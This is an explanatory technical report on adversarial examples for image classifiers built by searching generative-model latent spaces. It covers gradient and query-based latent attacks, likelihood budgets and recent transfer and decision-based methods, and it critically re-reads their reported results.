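# Adversarial examples made from the latent directions of generative models, and what latent dimensions mean

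## Classifiers, adversarial examples and latent spaces

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning classifier give it the wrong label, although people can easily see the right one. In the best-known kind, the attacker changes a photograph's pixels by amounts too small to notice. This report covers another kind, which relies on a generative model, a program that builds an image or other input from a short list of numbers called the latent code. The attacker changes the code and uses the model to generate a new image, in which a face is turned slightly or a handwritten digit has a thicker stroke. The attack works if the classifier's label changes but the right label does not. It is harder to check that the right label hasn't changed than it is with invisible pixel changes, because the new image may really show something else.

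### Classifiers and small changes to the input

A classifier $f$ takes an input $x$, here usually an image written as a vector of pixel values, and returns one of $k$ labels. A neural network computes one score per label, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and returns the most probable label. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly a network with parameters $\theta$ does on $x$ when the correct label is $y$. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. It is about 0.05 when that probability is 95% and about 3 when it is 5%. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the average loss small. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two labels tie for the top score, so an input that crosses it changes label. The boundary is flat for a linear classifier with two classes, which picks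 a label by the sign of $w^\top x + b$, but it can curve in complicated ways for a deep network.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked for the smallest change $r$, measured by Euclidean length, for which $f(x+r)$ equals a wrong label of the attacker's choosing and every pixel stays within its allowed range. This problem cannot feasibly be solved exactly for a deep network, but an approximate search found a barely visible change for every image they tried. The size of the change alone does not explain the errors. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, on pixels that run from 0 to 1, left handwritten digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Changes of about 0.06, aimed at a particular classifier, reduced its accuracy to zero.

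Most later work turns the problem round. It fixes a budget $\varepsilon$ and asks for the worst change $\delta$ within it:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|$ determines which changes count as small. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. A small $\varepsilon$ keeps the change hard to see and makes it safe to assume that the correct label of $x+\delta$ is still $y$. An attack through a generative model has no such bound on the pixels unless the attacker adds one, so the attacker has to ensure in some other way that the correct label is still $y$.

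Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ lists, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. If the loss were exactly linear around $x$, the best use of an $\ell_\infty$ budget would be to move every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

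$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

Their explanation of why this works is mostly arithmetic. In a linear classifier with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the step shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$, so with many pixels a lot of tiny changes add up to a large one. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits at 28 × 28 pixels, a step of $\varepsilon = 0.25$ gave a simple softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9%. (A quarter of the brightness range is not invisible, but people read such digits without difficulty.)

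Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from a random point within the budget, took many small signed steps of size $\alpha$, and after each one applied a projection $\Pi$ that returns the image to the allowed set. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget the projection just clips each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value:

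$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

Madry et al. restarted PGD from 100,000 random points for each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they granted that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

The same paper treats adversarial training as a contest in which training chooses $\theta$ to minimise the average of the loss that the attack maximises. In practice this means running PGD on the training images and training on the results. Networks trained this way kept an accuracy of more than 89% on MNIST, and 46% on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, against the strongest attacks tested. Robust accuracy, as this measure is called, is the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack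 and budget. It does not measure how the classifier handles changes outside the budget. A latent attack can easily exceed the budget, because redrawing a digit with a different slant can change many pixels by the full brightness range.

### Where a latent space comes from

A latent space is the space of all codes $z$ that a generator $G$ can turn into inputs. Three families of generative model have one, and they differ in whether they can also map a real image back to its code.

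The variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced, has the way back built in. It consists of two networks that train together. In the standard version the encoder takes $x$ and returns a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each latent coordinate $z_j$. A random draw from those normal distributions gives the code, and the decoder, which plays the part of $G$, turns the code back into an input. The training objective has two terms, one for reconstruction error and one that penalises codes for straying from a standard normal distribution. For a single coordinate the penalty is

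$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\right),$$

which is zero at $\mu_j = 0$, $\sigma_j = 1$ and rises to 2 if the mean moves out to 2. This keeps the codes of real inputs crowded around the origin, and so a code drawn at random from the standard normal distribution has a fair chance of decoding to something plausible. Codes far from the origin come with no such expectation, since training gave the decoder little data there. The codes can be much shorter than the inputs: Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, used 50 coordinates for MNIST digits of 784 pixels.

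A generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained a generator against a second network, the discriminator $D$, which estimates the probability that an image came from the real data:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

"Adversarial" here refers to the contest between the generator and the discriminator, not to adversarial examples. The code $z$ is random noise from a fixed distribution. With unlimited capacity and ideal training, the generator's outputs would have exactly the same distribution as the data, and the discriminator could do no better than output one half for every input. Real training falls short of that. The paper warns that the generator can map too many different codes to the same output and lose the variety of the data.

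A GAN only turns codes into images, so starting from a particular photograph $x$ requires finding a code for it, which is called inversion. One method starts with some code $z$ and follows the gradient that reduces the difference between $G(z)$ and $x$. Another trains an encoder afterwards, with the generator held fixed. Either method can fail, because the generator may be unable to produce that photograph.

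Latent diffusion models are in between. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) splits the work into two stages. First, an autoencoder learns to compress images and restore them. If its encoder shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 8 and stores four numbers per position, a 512 × 512 colour image (786,432 numbers) becomes a code of 16,384 numbers. A diffusion model then learns to generate such codes. Its training adds normally distributed noise to a code in many small steps until practically only noise remains, and a network learns to undo the steps. *MedIL* (2025), a paper on generating medical images, gives the formulas for adding the noise. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise, removes it step by step, and decodes the result once.

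For these models, "latent code" can therefore mean either the autoencoder's code or the noise from which generation starts. The encoder computes the autoencoder's code for any real image in one pass, but finding the starting noise that would lead to that image requires inversion. Rombach and colleagues designed the autoencoder to discard only detail that people cannot perceive, and left the content of the picture to the diffusion model. The autoencoder's code keeps the two-dimensional layout of the image, so changing one entry mostly alters one patch, while changing the starting noise can alter what the picture shows.

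An encoder does not guarantee an exact copy either. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) treats the autoencoder's reconstruction quality as an upper limit on the quality of the diffusion model's images, and reports that using more numbers per position raises that limit substantially. An attack on a real photograph $x$ starts from its reconstruction, which the classifier may already mislabel. Unless the experimenter first checks the classifier's label for the unmodified reconstruction, some apparent successes will be reconstruction errors.

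### Principal components and the data manifold

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a much older way to describe data with fewer numbers, and it needs no neural network. Take $N$ inputs $x_i$ with mean $\bar{x}$ and form the covariance matrix

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (x_i - \bar{x})(x_i - \bar{x})^\top .$$

The diagonal of the covariance matrix $C$ holds the variance of each variable, and the other entries show which variables rise and fall together. For any direction $v$ of length 1, the variance of the data along $v$ is $v^\top C v$. The direction with the most variance is the first principal component. It is an eigenvector of $C$, meaning a vector that $C$ stretches without turning. The stretching factor, called the eigenvalue, equals the variance along that direction. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones.

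Two variables are enough to see it. Suppose that four images have only two pixels each, with brightness measured from the average: (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each pixel has variance (9 + 9 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5, and their covariance is (9 + 9 − 1 − 1)/4 = 4, so

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvectors are $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, with eigenvalue 9, and $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, with eigenvalue 1. The first component, in which both pixels brighten together, accounts for 90% of the total variance of 10. Keeping only that component reduces each image from two numbers to one, which preserves (3, 3) exactly but turns (1, −1) into (0, 0). Changing an image only along the first component raises or lowers both pixels by the same amount. PCA does not use labels. If the class of these images depended on which pixel was brighter, the first component would hold no information about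 the class, despite accounting for 90% of the variance.

PCA is linear, so adding a given amount of one component changes every image by the same vector. A step along a latent direction goes through the generator, which is usually a nonlinear network, so the resulting change in pixels depends on the starting latent code.

That difference matters if the data are curved. The manifold assumption is that real inputs lie on or near a set with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels, called the data manifold. This is plausible because nearly every random setting of the pixels looks like static, and a photographed face can vary in pose, lighting and expression, but not in each pixel independently. In *Tutorial*, an introduction to VAEs for brain imaging, Vázquez-García, Martinez-Murcia and colleagues (2025) call the assumption a hypothesis and illustrate the curvature with points along a spiral.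 Two points on neighbouring turns are close in a straight line but far apart along the curve. PCA uses only straight directions, so it often fails to capture such a shape.

It remains an assumption. Nobody has an equation for the manifold of photographs, and real data may form several separate pieces of different dimensions, or thin out gradually with no clear edge. Researchers who speak of an on-manifold change therefore need a stand-in, and a common one is the set of everything a trained generator can produce. The stand-in can err in both directions, since a generator may miss some real images and may produce others that resemble nothing in the data. (Whether ordinary adversarial examples lie off the manifold is in dispute.)

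### Three meanings of "latent attack"

In this report, a latent attack keeps the generator $G$ and the classifier $f$ fixed and changes the code $z$ to search for one at which $f(G(z))$ is wrong. The term has two other meanings in the literature.

Kos and colleagues attacked the generative model itself. In their scenario, a sender compresses a picture with a VAE's encoder and a receiver restores it with the decoder. The attacker alters the picture's pixels so that it still looks harmless to the sender but the decoder reconstructs it as something else. Their "latent attack" changes the input until its code is close to the code of a target image. With "0" as the target on photographs of house numbers, roughly 85 of 100 altered images came out as convincing zeros. On MNIST, they also trained a classifier on the codes and attacked that instead. Its accuracy fell to zero, but many of the altered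 digits did not come out of the decoder as the target digit, so an attack that fools the classifier does not necessarily fool the decoder, even though both take the same code as input.

Other work changes the activations inside the classifier, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Szegedy and colleagues did this in 2013 to improve training, and in their early observations, changing the higher layers helped more than changing the input. But Goodfellow and colleagues found that changing the input usually worked better for networks whose activations have no upper limit, because these networks learnt to make their activations so large that the added change had little effect. There may also be no image that produces a given set of altered activations, and someone who can only submit images to the classifier would have to find one.

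*Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, defines "latent-space attacks" as changes to a network's internal representations. It includes both LatentPoison, which alters the codes of a VAE, and LAFEAT, which uses the internal features of the classifier under attack. The success rate of one doesn't predict the success rate of the other. A decoder has to turn LatentPoison's altered codes into images, so its results depend on the decoder's quality.

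## Searching a latent space for an input that changes the label

A latent attack on a given input $x$ starts from a code $z$ for which $G(z)$ resembles $x$, and looks for a nearby code $z'$ whose output gets the wrong label. With the same loss $L$ and correct label $y$ as in a pixel attack, the problem is

$$\max_{\|z'-z\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, G(z'), y).$$

Projected gradient descent also works on latent codes, but the gradient has to pass through the generator, which affects the kinds of change the attack finds. The budget $\varepsilon$ limits the change in the code, and equally large changes in the code can alter the image by different amounts.

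### One iteration of the search

Starting from the code of $x$, an attacker with access to both the generator and the classifier repeats five operations:

1. Generate the image $G(z')$ from the current code.
2. Run the classifier on the image and compute the loss.
3. Compute the input gradient $g = \nabla_x L$ and carry it back through the generator to the code.
4. Move the code a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
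5. If the code is now farther than $\varepsilon$ from $z$, project it back to the nearest allowed code.

The search ends when the label changes or the steps run out.

Carrying the gradient back is an application of the chain rule. The generator's Jacobian $J$ is a matrix with one row per pixel value and one column per latent coordinate. Each entry is the rate at which that pixel value changes as that coordinate rises. The gradient with respect to the code is

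$$\nabla_{z'} L = J^\top g.$$

Backpropagation, which also computes the gradients in ordinary training, produces $J^\top g$ directly, without forming $J$. For the latent diffusion autoencoder described earlier, whose codes have 16,384 numbers, $J$ would have about 13 billion entries.

Some latent directions change the image much more than others. At any code, the singular value decomposition of $J$ gives perpendicular latent directions $v_i$. A tiny step along $v_i$ moves the image along a matching pixel direction $u_i$, scaled by a factor $s_i$. The gradient's component along $v_i$ is $s_i\,(u_i^\top g)$, so it grows with how much a step along $v_i$ changes the image.

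Suppose a code has two coordinates, where a unit change in the first moves the image by 10 and a unit change in the second moves it by 1. Suppose also that a unit of pixel change raises the loss equally in either direction. The latent gradient is then proportional to (10, 1). A step of length 0.1 along it changes the coordinates by about 0.0995 and 0.00995, which moves the image by 0.995 and 0.00995. The image changes 100 times as much along the first direction as along the second because the factor is applied twice, once in computing the latent gradient and once in mapping the new code to an image.

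A change contributes to the latent gradient only if both $s_i$ and $u_i^\top g$ are nonzero. If the brightness of the background doesn't affect the classifier's output, $u_i^\top g$ is zero for that change, however easily the generator makes it. The search also misses a faint pixel pattern that no latent direction produces, even if the classifier is extremely sensitive to it, because the pattern's $s_i$ is zero.

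In the same example, a latent step of length 1 changes the image by 10 units in one direction and by 1 in the other, so $\varepsilon$ does not correspond to a fixed amount of image change. For a nonlinear generator, both numbers also vary from code to code. They depend on an arbitrary choice of scale as well. Doubling every code and having the generator halve it again would leave all the images unchanged but double every latent distance. Comparing classifiers by latent robust accuracy is therefore fair only if the tests use the same generator and the same budget $\varepsilon$.

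### The first latent searches

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2018) proposed an early form of the search in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, without gradients. They trained a GAN together with an encoder $I$, which they call an inverter. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), the inverter's training penalises both the reconstruction error on real inputs and the gap between a random code $z$ and $I(G(z))$. Their formulation asks for the nearest code that changes the label:

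$$\min_{z'} \|z' - I(x)\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(G(z')) \ne f(x).$$

The algorithm draws a batch of random changes whose lengths lie between $r$ and $r + \Delta r$, adds each to $I(x)$, generates an example from each resulting code, and classifies it. If no label changes, it widens the range by $\Delta r$. Otherwise it returns the code nearest to $I(x)$ that changed the label. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that a second version, which starts with a wide range and narrows it, took a quarter of the time with similar attack performance. Both versions need only the classifier's labels, so the attacker doesn't need access to its internals. They also suit text, where a gradient can't move one word slightly towards another. *Adversarial Examples* (2017) lists image classification, machine translation and textual entailment (deciding whether one sentence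 follows from another) as applications.

Random sampling becomes less efficient as codes get longer. If the decision boundary is roughly flat, a search along a typical random direction in 128 dimensions has to go about 11 times as far as the shortest path to reach the boundary, and in 16,384 dimensions about 128 times as far. The algorithm also compares each new label with the label of $x$, not with that of the reconstruction $G(I(x))$, so it can count a label change caused by reconstruction error as a success.

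Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, avoided inversion by not starting from a real input at all. Their GAN is class-conditional, meaning that its generator takes a label $y$ as well as a code, and it comes with its own auxiliary classifier $c$. The attack draws a random code $z^0$ with $m$ entries and minimises

$$-\log f(y_{\text{target}} \mid G(z,y)) \;+\; \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\{|z_i - z_i^0| - \varepsilon,\, 0\} \;-\; \lambda_2 \log c(y \mid G(z,y)),$$

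where $f(y_{\text{target}} \mid \cdot)$ is the probability that the attacked classifier gives to the attacker's chosen wrong label. The $\lambda_1$ term keeps each entry of the code within about $\varepsilon$ of its random starting value, since the search might otherwise arrive at the same image every time. The $\lambda_2$ term rewards images that the auxiliary classifier still assigns to $y$. This is a safeguard only if the two classifiers make different mistakes, which Song and colleagues offer as a hypothesis. One variant of the attack also adds a small amount of optimised pixel noise to the generated image.

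The latent attack's most striking results are against two certified defences for MNIST digits, which come with a proof that, for a given share of images, no change of up to 0.1 per pixel can alter the label. The proofs limit attacks that make such changes to a success rate of 35.0% on one classifier and 5.8% on the other. The latent attack achieved 86.6% and 88.8%, counting only images in which human annotators recognised the intended digit. The proofs still hold, because they cover small changes to existing images and the latent attack generated new ones. PGD on pixels needed a budget of 0.31 to reach 86.0% against the first classifier. The latent attack's success varied a lot by digit, and was only 48.3% and 57.3% for images meant as a 1.

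This attack can't test a classifier on a particular photograph. It also needs a generator for exactly the classes in question. Song and colleagues trained separate generators for MNIST, house numbers and faces labelled female or male.

### A budget based on likelihood

Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2021), in *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models*, gave the latent budget a meaning in terms of probability. They began with a kind of random noise that leaves the overall distribution of codes unchanged. For a noise level $\nu$ and a draw $\delta$ from the standard normal distribution,

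$$z' = \frac{z + \nu\,\delta}{\sqrt{1+\nu^2}}.$$

If $z$ follows a standard normal distribution, so does $z'$, because the division brings the variance from $1+\nu^2$ back to 1. The formula shrinks the code towards the origin, by 29% at $\nu = 1$, and then adds normal noise. The likelihood of this noise depends only on its $\ell_2$ norm, so bounding the likelihood also bounds the $\ell_2$ distance between $z'$ and the shrunken code.

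The attack runs PGD from the shrunken code and minimises the correct class's score minus the highest other score. To find the smallest change that works, it starts with a large limit on the size of the change, then restarts with the limit set to the size of the last successful change. Shrinking the code matters because the attack tends to push codes outwards, into regions where the generator had little training. With $\nu = 0.5$, about half of the smallest successful changes to faces had visible artefacts, and image quality was better at $\nu = 1$.

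For each of three tasks (MNIST digits, male or female faces from the CelebA dataset, and bedrooms or churches from LSUN), the researchers trained fifteen classifiers in five groups of three. Two groups trained on images with visible random noise, which also makes networks harder to fool with small pixel changes. The generative models were separate for each class, so that a changed code should still produce the original class. The results for faces at $\nu = 1$ were:

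| Training | Accuracy | Smallest pixel change | Smallest latent change | Latent robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass through the data | 94.3% | 0.0023 | 0.065 | 16.9% |
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 0.0028 | 0.088 | 26.3% |
| Ordinary, with augmented images | 96.3% | 0.0029 | 0.084 | 25.4% |
| Noisy images | 96.2% | 0.0118 | 0.079 | 18.8% |
| Noisy and augmented images | 94.8% | 0.0128 | 0.074 | 16.3% |

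(The changes are average $\ell_2$ norms divided by the square root of the number of entries. Latent robust accuracy uses a limit of 0.1 on the same scale.)

Training on noise made the smallest pixel change that altered the label about four times as large, but it did not improve latent robustness, which was highest in the most accurate group. Buzhinsky and colleagues also found that accuracy and latent robustness were positively associated on the other datasets. They call the relation between pixel and latent robustness inconclusive because its sign depended on the measure across faces and scenes.

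On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, both correlations were positive, at 0.47 to 0.68 with accuracy and 0.16 to 0.57 with pixel robustness. With only five classifiers, this is weak evidence for either relation. A clearer result is that a network with adversarial training withstood pixel changes about 14 times as large as the next best network did, but latent changes only 4% larger. Pixel robustness still had some effect in the face and scene experiments. The images that fooled the noise-trained networks were farther from the starting image in pixels, though at similar latent distances, so the search must have ended in directions where the generator changes the image more.

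Inversion error was large in this study. The face reconstructions differed from the originals by 0.175 to 0.205 on the table's scale, more than 60 times the smallest pixel change that fooled an ordinary classifier. Ordinary classifiers still labelled 98.4% of the reconstructions correctly, but each attack started from a picture noticeably different from the one in the dataset. The classifiers trained for the study were also small, with at most 497,000 parameters.

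### Latent Transfer Attack

Current attacks have mostly stopped using a generator trained on a single dataset, and they no longer rely on a latent $\varepsilon$. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, March 2026) searches the latent space of the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, a widely used latent diffusion model. The autoencoder was trained on a large and varied set of images, so it can serve as the generator for all of ImageNet.

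Theirs is a transfer attack, which means that the attacker computes gradients on a classifier of their own, the surrogate, and hopes that the resulting images fool other classifiers too. The search minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[L(\theta, t(G(z)), y)\big] + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\{|G(z)_i - x_i| - \varepsilon,\, 0\},$$

where $t$ is a random resizing and cropping and $n$ is the number of pixel values. The autoencoder works at 256 × 256 pixels while many classifiers take 224 × 224, and averaging over random transformations favours changes that survive the conversion. The budget $\varepsilon$ is now in pixels, at 16/255. It is only a penalty, because clipping the pixels and encoding the result again would disturb the code. Every ten steps the attack also blurs the change to the code slightly. One attack takes 150 steps.

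The test used 1,000 ImageNet images, three surrogates and nine target models. Five targets were convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image, and four were vision transformers, which process it as a sequence of patches. The baselines were six attacks on pixels (P2FA, BFA, MFAA, ANDA, GI-FGSM and ILPD) and DiffAttack, which uses a diffusion model. The published averages count the surrogate among the targets, where success is close to 100%. Leaving it out gives these success rates:

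| Surrogate | Latent attack, eight other models | Best baseline | Latent attack, transformer ViT-B/16 | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 88.7% | 82.2% (BFA) | 71.3% | 49.5% (BFA) |
| ResNet-152 | 91.5% | 89.4% (P2FA) | 81.7% | 66.6% (BFA) |
| VGG-16 | 98.3% | 76.7% (ILPD) | 93.7% | 38.8% (DiffAttack) |

With the ResNet-50 surrogate, the attack's advantage comes entirely from the transformers, as P2FA did slightly better on each of the other convolutional networks. The attack also had the highest success rate against each of the five defences tested, averaging 70.8% with the ResNet-50 surrogate, against 47.9% for the strongest baseline. The gains were especially large against defences that try to clean the image before classifying it.

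Shaar and colleagues attribute the good transfer to the decoder, which turns small changes in the code into smooth, broad changes in the image. On 100 images, they measured much less fine-grained noise than the pixel attacks produce. This smoothness could plausibly explain the transfer, but that hasn't been established. Using a generative model isn't enough for good transfer, since DiffAttack also uses one and averaged only 51.1% with the same surrogate.

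Some images from the full attack must exceed the pixel limit of 16/255. If no pixel value moved by more than that, every image would have a peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of image fidelity, of at least 24.05 decibels, but the average was 22.26. Any baseline that kept to 16/255 was therefore allowed smaller changes. Reconstruction error alone takes up much of the limit. Encoding and decoding an image without attacking it gave 25.98 decibels, a typical error of about 13/255 per pixel value, and counted as a successful attack 10.2% of the time.

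People also notice the changes. Eight participants looked at single images and judged whether each was original or modified. They judged 91.5% of the clean images to be original, compared with 57.0% of DiffAttack's images and 19.0% of the latent attack's. Blurring the code reduces the damage, but it lowered the average success rate from 96.8% to 82.0% when tested without the random transformations and the pixel penalty.

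### Latent Geometric Chords

Many deployed classifiers return only a label. For this setting, newer searches have replaced Zhao and colleagues' random sampling and use each returned label to estimate where the decision boundary lies. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, May 2026) adapted one such method, CGBA, from pixels to the latent space of an autoencoder.

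Their main change deals with inversion error. With $z_s$ as the code of the real image $x$, the attack submits

$$x + G(z') - G(z_s),$$

with pixel values clipped to the allowed range. At $z' = z_s$ this is exactly $x$, whatever the autoencoder gets wrong. Only the difference between two generated images reaches the classifier, so most of the reconstruction error cancels.

The search first moves outwards from $z_s$ in a random latent direction until the label changes, then finds a boundary code $z_b$ by repeatedly halving the interval between the two codes. Next, it makes small random changes to $z_b$ and queries the classifier after each one. It estimates the direction perpendicular to the boundary by adding up the changes that give the wrong label and subtracting the rest. It then looks for a new boundary code along a semicircle with $z_s$ and $z_b$ at its ends. No point on the semicircle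 is farther from $z_s$ than $z_b$ is, so the latent change never grows from one round to the next.

The researchers attacked four ImageNet classifiers with 200 images each, or 200 pairs of images for targeted attacks, in which the attacker picks the wrong label. The baselines CGBA, HSJA and Sign-OPT search among pixels. After 10,000 queries, the average $\ell_2$ norms of the change to the image were:

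| Target | Any wrong label: latent | Best baseline | Chosen label: latent | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.38 | 4.66 (HSJA) | 12.8 | 21.6 (HSJA) |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.32 | 3.25 (Sign-OPT) | 8.8 | 18.5 (HSJA) |
| VGG-16 | 3.08 | 2.29 (Sign-OPT) | 10.0 | 17.3 (HSJA) |
| Vision transformer | 3.10 | 1.71 (CGBA) | 6.3 | 10.7 (HSJA) |

The latent search is clearly better when the attacker chooses the label. When any wrong label will do, pixel searches found smaller changes on two of the four classifiers. For targeted attacks on ResNet-50, the latent search reduced the size of the change by a factor of 1.7 relative to HSJA. The sixfold reduction that Khine and colleagues highlight is relative to CGBA, which did badly in that test.

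Success rates need a quality threshold here because the attacker already has an image with the wrong label and is only trying to bring it closer to the original. For targeted attacks, Khine and colleagues required a structural similarity of at least 0.75, where identical images score 1. They report nearly 100% success for their method and complete failure for CGBA and HSJA. But HSJA's images for the vision transformer averaged 0.847 after 10,000 queries, so some must have met the threshold, and HSJA can't have failed completely at every query budget.

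A single autoencoder trained on ImageNet also worked on photographs of places and faces. The earlier Latent-HSJA searches the latent space of a GAN that produces only faces, and its inversion errors remain in the final image. In an attack on a face-identification network, the similarity of Latent-HSJA's images to the originals stalled at 0.811 after 10,000 queries, while the new method reached 0.9999. Replacing the new method's autoencoder with one built on ResNet-50 raised the average change in targeted attacks on the vision transformer from 6.3 to 10.9, but raised the median only from 5.6 to 6.2, so a minority of hard images account for most of the difference.

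Khine and colleagues also say that their formula can raise the number of dimensions in the search space from $k$ to as many as $2k$. That bound applies to differences between any two generated images. For one photograph, $z_s$ is fixed and the reachable images are the generator's outputs, all shifted by $x - G(z_s)$, so the search has at most $k$ dimensions. The shift makes the attack start from the real photograph. It also means that the submitted images are generally not outputs of the generator, so they do not count as on-manifold under the usual definition, which uses the generator's outputs as a stand-in for the manifold.

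## Moving along one coordinate or one attribute direction

A free search can change every entry of the latent code at once, and the attacker may be unable to say afterwards what changed in the image. Many attacks restrict the search so that the attacker knows in advance what will change. The simplest restriction is to change only one latent coordinate $z_j$. If that coordinate controls stroke thickness, the attacker can report that the classifier mislabels a certain 7 once its strokes are thick enough. However, the attacker cannot combine coordinates, and the chosen one may hardly affect the classifier.

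An attacker can also add the same latent vector to every code. The vector may mix many coordinates and be hard to describe, but the share of inputs it fools is evidence about the classifier as a whole. This attack is weaker than a free search because it doesn't adapt to each image. Other attacks use directions tied to a named attribute, such as hair colour or eyeglasses. Their results are the easiest to interpret, but they cover only labelled attributes, and a direction named after one attribute may change others too.

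### The distance to the decision boundary

The loss of strength is easy to calculate when everything is linear. Let the generator be $G(z) = c + \sum_j z_j g_j$, where the column $g_j$ is the change in the image per unit of $z_j$. Let the classifier choose between two labels by the sign of the score $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$. Moving coordinate $j$ by $t$ adds $t g_j$ to the image, so the new score is

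$$s(x + t g_j) = s(x) + t\,(w \cdot g_j).$$

The label flips where the score passes zero, at

$$t = -\frac{s(x)}{w \cdot g_j}.$$

If $w \cdot g_j = 0$, no movement along the coordinate will ever change the label.

Suppose an image has two pixels, with $g_1 = (3, 0)$, $g_2 = (0, 1)$, $w = (0.2, 1)$ and $s(x) = 1$. Then $w \cdot g_1 = 0.6$ and $w \cdot g_2 = 1$, so the label flips at $t \approx -1.67$ along the first coordinate and at $t = -1$ along the second. The first coordinate changes the image three times as much per unit, but it changes a pixel with a weight of only 0.2, compared with 1 for the other pixel. Flipping the label therefore takes a change of 5 in the first pixel or 1 in the second.

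A free search would move both coordinates, by −0.44 and −0.74, a latent distance of 0.86. Restricting the attack to the second coordinate therefore adds little distance here. The restriction can add much more when the code is long. If 50 coordinates all affect the score equally, moving only one of them takes $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7, times the distance a free search needs.

The formula also shows why a shared vector fools the classifier on only some inputs. Lowering $z_2$ by 1 lowers every score by 1, so it flips the labels of images that scored between 0 and 1. An image with a score of 3 keeps its label, and one already below zero moves further from the boundary.

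With a nonlinear generator, $g_j$ is column $j$ of the Jacobian at the current code, and with a nonlinear classifier, the gradient of its score replaces $w$. Both change as the code moves, so the formula gives only a first estimate of the crossing distance. Suppose the second pixel in the example starts to darken at the predicted rate, but its value can fall by only 0.8 before it reaches black. The score then stops at 0.2 and the label never flips, although the formula predicted a flip at $t = -1$. In practice, an attacker recalculates after each short step, or generates images along the direction and classifies each one. Large steps can miss a short interval where the label is wrong.

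### One coordinate at a time

Each coordinate should control one visible feature if people are to interpret it. In *Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples via Feature Manipulation*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a VAE with this aim. They added a penalty on statistical dependence between the coordinates to encourage them to vary separately. They also trained a second network to predict the digit's class from the code, and trained the encoder to make that prediction fail, so that the coordinates would capture features common to all digits. Of the 20 coordinates used for MNIST, they picked out 11 that they could interpret, including the crook of the horizontal stroke, thickness, rotation and width.

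Their attack is a widening random search like Zhao and colleagues', but it changes only one coordinate and continues until enough of the sampled changes alter the label. The generated digit must also pass a threshold of structural similarity to the original. Against a small convolutional network with 99.1% accuracy, changing one particular coordinate succeeded on more than 80% of digits, and every digit had at least one coordinate that worked.

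An ordinary latent attack, which perturbed the whole code at random, scored 0% in the same test. This shows that label-changing perturbations are much more common along a well-chosen coordinate than in the whole latent space, but not that the ordinary attack is weaker. A digit counted as fooled only if at least 10% of the sampled changes altered its label, whereas a real attacker needs just one. The test also sampled changes at random rather than using a gradient search, which would have found the most effective combination of coordinates directly.

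Some of the changes to single coordinates were probably large, because the tests varied these coordinates from −10 to 10 and the VAE's training pushes each one towards a standard deviation of 1.

The method was less convincing on faces. Twenty coordinates are too few for faces, so the researchers used 256 feature maps of 64 × 64 numbers and treated each map as one factor. They chose four maps that seemed to control lighting, smile, beard and age. The average structural similarity to the original image was about 0.31 for faces, compared with 0.82 for digits.

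### One vector for every input

Wang, Chen and colleagues also tested whether a coordinate change that fools the classifier on one digit works on others of the same class, by applying each such change to 100 new digits. More than 70% of these changes fooled the classifier on 20% of the new digits, and the highest success rate they report is roughly 30%. This is far below the success rate of changes fitted to individual digits. We would expect this from the linear example, since a fixed change only moves an input across the boundary if the input is close enough to it.

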